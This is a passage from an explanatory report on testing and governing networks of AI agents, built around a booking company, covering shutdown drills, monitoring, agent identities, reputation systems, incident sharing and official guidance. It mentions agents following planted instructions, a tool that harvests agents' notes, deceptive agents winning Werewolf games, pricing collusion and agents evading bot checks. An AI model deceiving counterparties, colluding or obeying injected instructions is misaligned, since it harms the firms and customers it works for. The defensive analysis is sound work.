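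Reid and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing how many errors reviewers catch under their normal workload with how many they catch when given enough time. If a reviewer finds six of every ten errors on a busy morning and nine when unhurried, she has too much work. If she finds six in both cases, her screen probably doesn't show the information she needs.

A shutdown drill should begin while the network is busy. Tomasz can start an agent with three helpers, schedule a task for later and leave a payment pending, then have the person on call stop everything. He should time the shutdown until the last action in the payment service's own records, rather than until the agents report that they have stopped. He should check again the next morning in case the scheduled task has started.

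The company can test recovery by restoring a saved state in the isolated network. An agent restored to its 9:00 state has no record of the deposit it paid at 9:05 and may pay it again. The test passes only if the restored orders match the payments and the agent's memory no longer contains whatever caused the failure. The company should also record how long the recovery took and how much good work it erased.

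Logs need testing too. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a sample of completed jobs and asking them to work out what happened, on what evidence, and where somebody could have intervened. If the testers plant a fault in the sample, they know the right answer and can measure how long the reviewers took, which handoffs they missed and how confident they were. A confident wrong account is the worst result, because the company would probably fix the wrong agent.

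One control can hide the failure of another. If the payment service rejects every duplicate, nobody will notice that the hourly comparison has stopped working. The company should switch off one control at a time in the isolated network and check that the next one catches the fault.

### What to watch and when to test again

Error messages and timeouts will miss the quiet failures that Zhou and colleagues found, so the company also has to examine work that appears to have succeeded. It should watch:

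- a random sample of completed bookings, compared with the venues' own records
- retries, rejected messages and waiting times on each link, compared with the first month of use
- new readers, writers and outside addresses that are missing from the map
- blocked actions, because a sudden rise may mean an attack and a fall to zero may mean that the check is broken
- planted errors that reviewers miss
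- complaints, including those from people who aren't customers

Some changes make old test results unreliable even if none of these measures has moved:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or new instructions | The agent's own tests, its pairs and the deliberate faults |
| A new tool or tool description | Hostile-message tests for every agent that reads the description |
| A new counterparty | Its pairs, then a small live trial with that counterparty alone |
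| A new permission | Hostile-message tests, the calculation of the largest possible loss, and the shutdown drill |
| Many more orders or agents | Tests under heavy load, including planted errors for reviewers |

The company may not hear when a supplier updates a hosted model or a venue replaces its agent. Running 20 fixed test orders each morning would catch some of these changes. If an update makes 10 per cent of such orders fail, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will fail that morning. If it makes only 1 per cent fail, the chance is 18 per cent.

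Some systems also change themselves. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each lasting change as a repair that needs its own version and new tests. That is impractical for an agent that saves notes every hour. The company could instead let new notes expire after each job unless somebody has tested them.

### Too many states to test

Critics of such testing would be largely right to argue that a network of adaptive agents has too many possible states for any test to cover, and that it will behave differently in use anyway. Ten agents that can each be in one of five states have 9,765,625 combinations (5¹⁰). Trying each for one minute would take more than 18 years, and the same starting point can lead to different results. According to *FLARE* (2026), which proposes an automated way to test agent networks, no existing work formally describes the range of behaviour such a network can produce.

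Agents also adapt to each other, and the links between them can change after the test. Reid and colleagues say that simplified simulations leave a wide gap between what a firm evaluates beforehand and what happens in deployment. If rival booking services change tactics next month, a test against copies of their old agents may be a poor guide to the new market.

Even if many states remain untested, a single failed run proves that a failure is possible. Matched runs with and without a control can show whether it helps under the conditions of the test. Drills can show how long it takes to stop the agents.

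Some limits don't depend on what the agents do. To test whether the payment service enforces a $500 limit, Tomasz can send it orders directly, including one for $501 and two large ones at once. He doesn't need to predict what an agent might write, because the service receives only the order. The test covers a small piece of software with few states, so the company can rely on the result even when the agents behave unexpectedly.

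A failure rate from testing is an especially poor guide to real use when an agent has many tools and deals with strangers. More test runs won't help much, so the company should reduce the agent's authority until the company could bear the worst outcome still possible within the remaining limits.

### Evidence for an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer, such as an insurer or a large customer, can't repeat all this work. A summary that says "300 tests passed" isn't enough, so the reviewer should ask for:

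- The versions of every model, instruction and tool in the tests, next to those in use today.
- The stopping conditions, with proof that they are older than the results.
- The number of runs, different tasks and failures, along with every run that the company left out and why.
- A failure that the tests found and the change that followed. If months of testing found nothing, the tests were probably too easy.
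- Full records of several deliberate faults, including one that struck the retry as well.
- The share of planted errors that reviewers caught, and how busy they were at the time.
- A shutdown drill at an hour that the reviewer chooses.
- A complete account of one real booking, which the reviewer picks and the company reconstructs from its logs while the reviewer watches.

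## Protections that one application cannot supply alone

The booking company can show a reviewer all of its own records. It can't show who owns the accounts that send it enquiries, or what rival services' agents are doing in the same market. Protection against failures of that kind depends on other organisations taking part. The table draws mainly on the August 2026 study by Reid and colleagues:

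| Protection | Who could run it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identities tied to principals | A marketplace for its members, or a public or non-profit issuer for everyone | Technical standards are ready, but there is no widely trusted issuer |
| Limits on identities per party | Whoever issues the identities | Not available for agents in general |
| Shared reputation | A platform, or several registries together | Early projects, with no reliable defence against fake identities or inflated praise |
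| Joined records | Firms with an agreement between them | Firms can build this with known methods |
| Monitoring of a whole market | The marketplace's operator | Possible inside one marketplace, missing elsewhere |
| A common way to stop activity | Each platform for itself | Nothing works across platforms |
| Exchange of incident reports | An industry body, a government agency or the parties to an agreement | Public databases exist, but miss most failures that firms contain |

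### Identities that lead back to a principal

An issuer checks who a principal is, then gives the principal's agent a credential, a small file that the issuer has signed. When the agent contacts the booking company, software checks the signature and the expiry date. The company then knows whom to hold responsible, but it still can't tell whether the agent's request is safe to act on.

Reid and colleagues say that agents lack an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that issues the certificates websites use for encrypted connections. Issuing agent identities would be harder than issuing those certificates. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, which a computer can do in seconds. An issuer of agent identities would have to find out which person or company is behind each agent, and somebody would have to pay for that. Commercial platforms can issue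 identities to their own agents but have no incentive to cover anyone else's, and people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer.

Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because no central service is connected to every party that might check it. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly. If credentials last an hour, a thief can use a stolen one for an hour at most, but a million agents would need 24 million renewals a day. An outage at the issuer could also stop long-running agents in the middle of a job.

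Payment companies have made some progress. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, which lets the merchant and both banks involved in a purchase see that an agent made it. Banks already know who their cardholders are, which helps.

An identity system also has to limit how many identities one party can hold, or a Sybil attack remains easy. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one for every 88. Owning 88 agents isn't fraud, so a cap on agents would be crude. Reid and colleagues suggest allowing each person one root credential and tying every agent to its principal. A rating system could then count endorsements from one owner's 88 agents as one. Attackers could still buy or steal other people's credentials, and a company could get extra ones by registering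 subsidiaries.

### Reputation that follows an agent

In a shared reputation system, each party to a deal files a report under the other's verified identity, and later counterparties can look up these reports. MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry, run by many operators, that records measures such as accuracy, timeliness and incident counts for agents.

A high average success rate can hide a large fraud. Suppose a venue's agent handles 100 deposits of $50 honestly, then takes $5,000 for a hall that doesn't exist. Its success rate is still 99 per cent. Reid and colleagues call this last-mile betrayal. Records should therefore show the value of past deals, and the booking company should limit its first large payment to anyone whose good reports all come from small deals.

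When language models summarise reports, they tend to give praise more weight than criticism, so the system has to encourage negative reports. A well-rated agent also attracts more business and so collects more ratings, while a better newcomer may never get a first customer.

Sometimes a counterparty needs proof of only one claim, not a history. Cryptographic methods let an agent prove, for example, that a customer has enough money without revealing the balance. Such a proof covers less than a reputation does, but it is harder to inflate.

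### Records, monitoring and a common stop

If the booking company says a venue's agent confirmed a hall and the venue denies it, each firm's log gives only one side's account. To join the logs, the firms need identities that both recognise and a way to detect later alterations. For example, each firm could keep its own records and send a shared service an hourly digital fingerprint of them. If the venue later changes an entry, its records will no longer match the fingerprint. A fingerprint can't reveal an entry the venue never made, but the booking company's log of the same exchange might.

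An operator that sees every participant's actions can find patterns that no single participant could. Each booking service has a record of the dates it is holding, but only the operator of a platform that all the venues use could see that a dozen services are holding the same Saturday. Reid and colleagues propose looking for synchronised price changes and bids that reinforce each other. They would also require participants to share data from their own monitoring.

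In one example, a marketplace automatically suspends sellers whose prices rise together. That seems too harsh, because a large market produces many false alarms. Two hundred sellers make 19,900 pairs, so even if all of them were innocent, a monitor with a monthly false alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag 199 pairs each month. The marketplace should investigate flagged sellers first, and suspend them automatically only where waiting would do serious harm.

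They also advise keeping secret what triggers limits on shared resources, so that agents can't game the limits. A firm that the platform cuts off then can't check whether the platform applied the rule fairly, but an independent auditor who knows the thresholds could check on the firm's behalf.

Automated trading contributed to the flash crash of 2010, in which American shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall sharply, and a halt works because the trades pass through the exchange. But an agent planning a wedding might use a booking site, a payment service and a directory of tools, each run by a different operator, and stopping one leaves the others running.

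Stopping agents across all the operators' systems would require a signal that every operator recognises, a rule about who can send it, and a plan for half-finished jobs. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the operators together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business. Attackers would also have reason to forge the signal. Requiring two operators to sign it would make forgery harder but delay a genuine stop.

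### Exchanging incident reports

Firms could often learn more from failures caught in time than from the publicly reported harms in collections such as the AI Incident Database. Suppose an attacker changes a popular tool so that it asks each agent for a copy of its working notes. Forty firms each see one odd request and dismiss it. If they shared reports, somebody could trace all forty requests to the same tool within hours.

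A useful report would name the shared component and its version, describe the first visible sign of the failure, and explain what stopped it. Reporting embarrasses the firm that does it and mostly benefits others, which is a good reason to make it a condition of membership. Removing the firm's name would encourage honesty, but its counterparties might then not know to check their own systems.

### What an agreement should settle

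The booking company and a venue don't have to wait for a worldwide system. They could agree on terms like these:

| Subject | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The venue's agent can offer dates and prices. It can't ask for guest lists or move the exchange to another service |
| Meanings of terms | "Confirmed" means that the venue has issued a code, and "total" includes tax and cleaning |
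| Testing duties | The firms test their agents together twice a year and after either changes its model |
| Access to logs | Each firm provides its records of a disputed booking within two working days, without other customers' details |
| Notice of incidents | Each warns the other within four hours if its agent may have followed a planted instruction |
| Liability | The firm whose agent breaks these terms pays the other's losses, up to $10,000 a booking |
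| Disputes | Either firm can cancel within 24 hours. After that a named arbitrator decides, and signed messages outweigh an agent's summary |

The last row matters because both firms may sincerely claim their agent acted correctly. Reid and colleagues recommend naming the arbitrator and the standards of evidence beforehand. They also recommend a joint plan for data leaks.

To test their agents together, the firms need an environment where each can connect its agent without sharing the agent's instructions. Such tests can expose failures, such as an agent revealing a client's budget under pressure, but they can't prove that an agent lacks a harmful ability its owner wants to hide, because the agent may behave differently once real money is involved.

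Separate agreements between firms become unmanageable as a market grows. Forty firms would need 780 agreements to cover every pair, but only 40 signatures on a common rulebook. The firms could write the rulebook together, or a marketplace could require firms to sign it before joining. Even then, agents built with Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's tools may be unable to use the same identity service unless those companies make their systems compatible.

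An agreement mainly protects the people who sign it, so the marketplace or a regulator has to require any strict clause about collusion.

### Two options in open environments

When no agreement covers a counterparty, a firm has to choose between the two options that Reid and colleagues describe. It can confine its agent narrowly, or it can use a more capable agent that deals only with agents that meet shared standards.

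A firm can confine its agent without anyone's help. The booking company could let strangers' agents ask about dates and prices, and have its own agents answer only from approved information. It could also make sure that none of its agents' tools, even in combination, could do serious harm. One tester would play a hostile counterparty, and another would play the agent's own model and try to break out of the restrictions. But an agent this restricted can't negotiate or handle an unusual request.

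An agent of the second kind has to find suitable counterparties, verify that they meet the standards, and connect to registries that its owner doesn't control. Agents in the AI Village experiment have added themselves to public registries, and a listing proves very little if agents can add themselves. Directories of tools have a similar weakness. Research from the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Reid and colleagues, found signs of AI authorship in 6 per cent of tools on Model Context Protocol servers in early 2025 and 62 per cent a year later. There may be no one who reviewed an AI-written tool or can withdraw it, although AI authorship alone doesn't make a tool bad.

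An agent can also meet every technical standard and still cheat. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, agents with the deceiving role won 70 per cent of their games, whereas the two sides win about equally often when competent humans play. Detection by agents is therefore a poor substitute for limits on what a dishonest counterparty can gain.

A firm can use the two designs for different actions, although Reid and colleagues describe them as polar opposites. In late 2026, confinement is the only one a firm can rely on for costly actions. The booking company might let a verified agent place a four-hour hold, refuse the same request from an anonymous agent, and let neither arrange a refund.

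### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance's recommendations are not legally binding.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, listing it in a trusted registry and refusing access to unregistered agents. They also recommend authenticating every call between agents, keeping a unified log of agents' interactions, and scoring each agent's trustworthiness, with the score lowered after unusual behaviour. For threats that cross organisations, they advise firms to work with AI developers and governments to compile and share information.

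Most of this advice assumes that one organisation runs the registry and can read the logs. The agencies give little advice on handling an agent that belongs to someone else, beyond checking outside components and controlling handoffs. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would arguably rule out letting the booking agent make payments.

Two of the agencies' recommendations need care. Mutual transport layer security, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity, protects the connection but doesn't leave a signed message that the booking company could show an arbitrator. The agencies say it ensures that a sender can't later deny a message, but their separate advice to sign commands comes closer to achieving that. They also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but don't ask for those agents to use different models,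 so the agents may all make the same mistake.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May and updated it in June. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presented the first version as guidance in January. Version 1.5 also covers risks from interacting agents, such as pricing agents from different organisations settling on higher prices. IMDA warns that outcomes are harder to test and anticipate when agents interact across organisations, especially if a firm can't inspect the other organisation's system. It also asks firms to define their responsibilities towards outside suppliers. IMDA calls the framework a living document, so any contract that cites it should name the version.

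In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its cyber security centre released a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to AI agents, as Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards* reports. The centre asked for comments by 2 April 2026 and said that the work might lead to a demonstration project, which would cover how organisations authenticate agents and define their permissions, mainly within their own systems. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's initiatives aren't binding but often influence regulators' expectations and procurement standards. The booking company may therefore first encounter them as a condition in a large customer's contract.

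### Privacy, targets, platforms and outsiders

An agent identity that can be traced to its principal can expose a great deal about that person. If someone's agent uses one identifier to book a clinic, a union meeting and a solicitor, anyone who combines the three records learns something that none of the counterparties needed to know. The agent could use a different identifier with each counterparty, and the issuer could reveal the principal only under agreed conditions. But the issuer would still have to keep some information about everybody to stop people from enrolling twice. Counterparties can also infer secrets from what an agent refuses or concedes, whatever identifier it uses.

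Monitoring raises the same concern, although it doesn't always require personal data. In a 2025 trial by Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' records. Banks have a shared interest in detecting fraud, but competing sellers may be less willing to share data about their pricing.

Shared registers would also attract attackers, because a single register of identities or a collection of reports about unrepaired flaws would be worth far more to a thief than one firm's files. Storing digital fingerprints of records instead of the full records reduces what a thief can take. Dividing a register among several operators limits the damage from one breach but creates more places to break into. If each of ten identity issuers has an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of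 at least one such breach is 18 per cent. An attacker who needs only one false identity can choose the weakest issuer.

A dominant platform is well placed both to build these protections and to abuse them. It could give its own agents better ratings, study rivals' prices through its monitoring, or make a seller's reputation worthless elsewhere. Reid and colleagues do not address this problem, because they treat a platform's agents like any other participant's and leave market failures out of their analysis. They do warn that identity systems are prone to lock-in, and that no institution has clearly taken on the job of connecting rival systems. Outside audits, a separate operator for the register and the right to take a reputation elsewhere would all help limit such abuse, but nobody has yet explained why a platform that profits from keeping its users would accept these measures voluntarily.

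Voluntary schemes leave gaps even when most agents take part. If 70 per cent take part and agents pair up at random, only 49 per cent of pairs will have both agents in the scheme. Members could refuse risky dealings with outsiders, which would give outsiders a reason to join. But refusing would also exclude charities and individuals who can't afford the checks, and it wouldn't keep out an attacker with valid credentials.

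A country could require participation by law, but only within its jurisdiction. Reid and colleagues leave legal duties to lawyers and regulators. Such a duty would also be hard to enforce against an agent that poses as a person, because agents can increasingly pass the tests websites use to keep software out.
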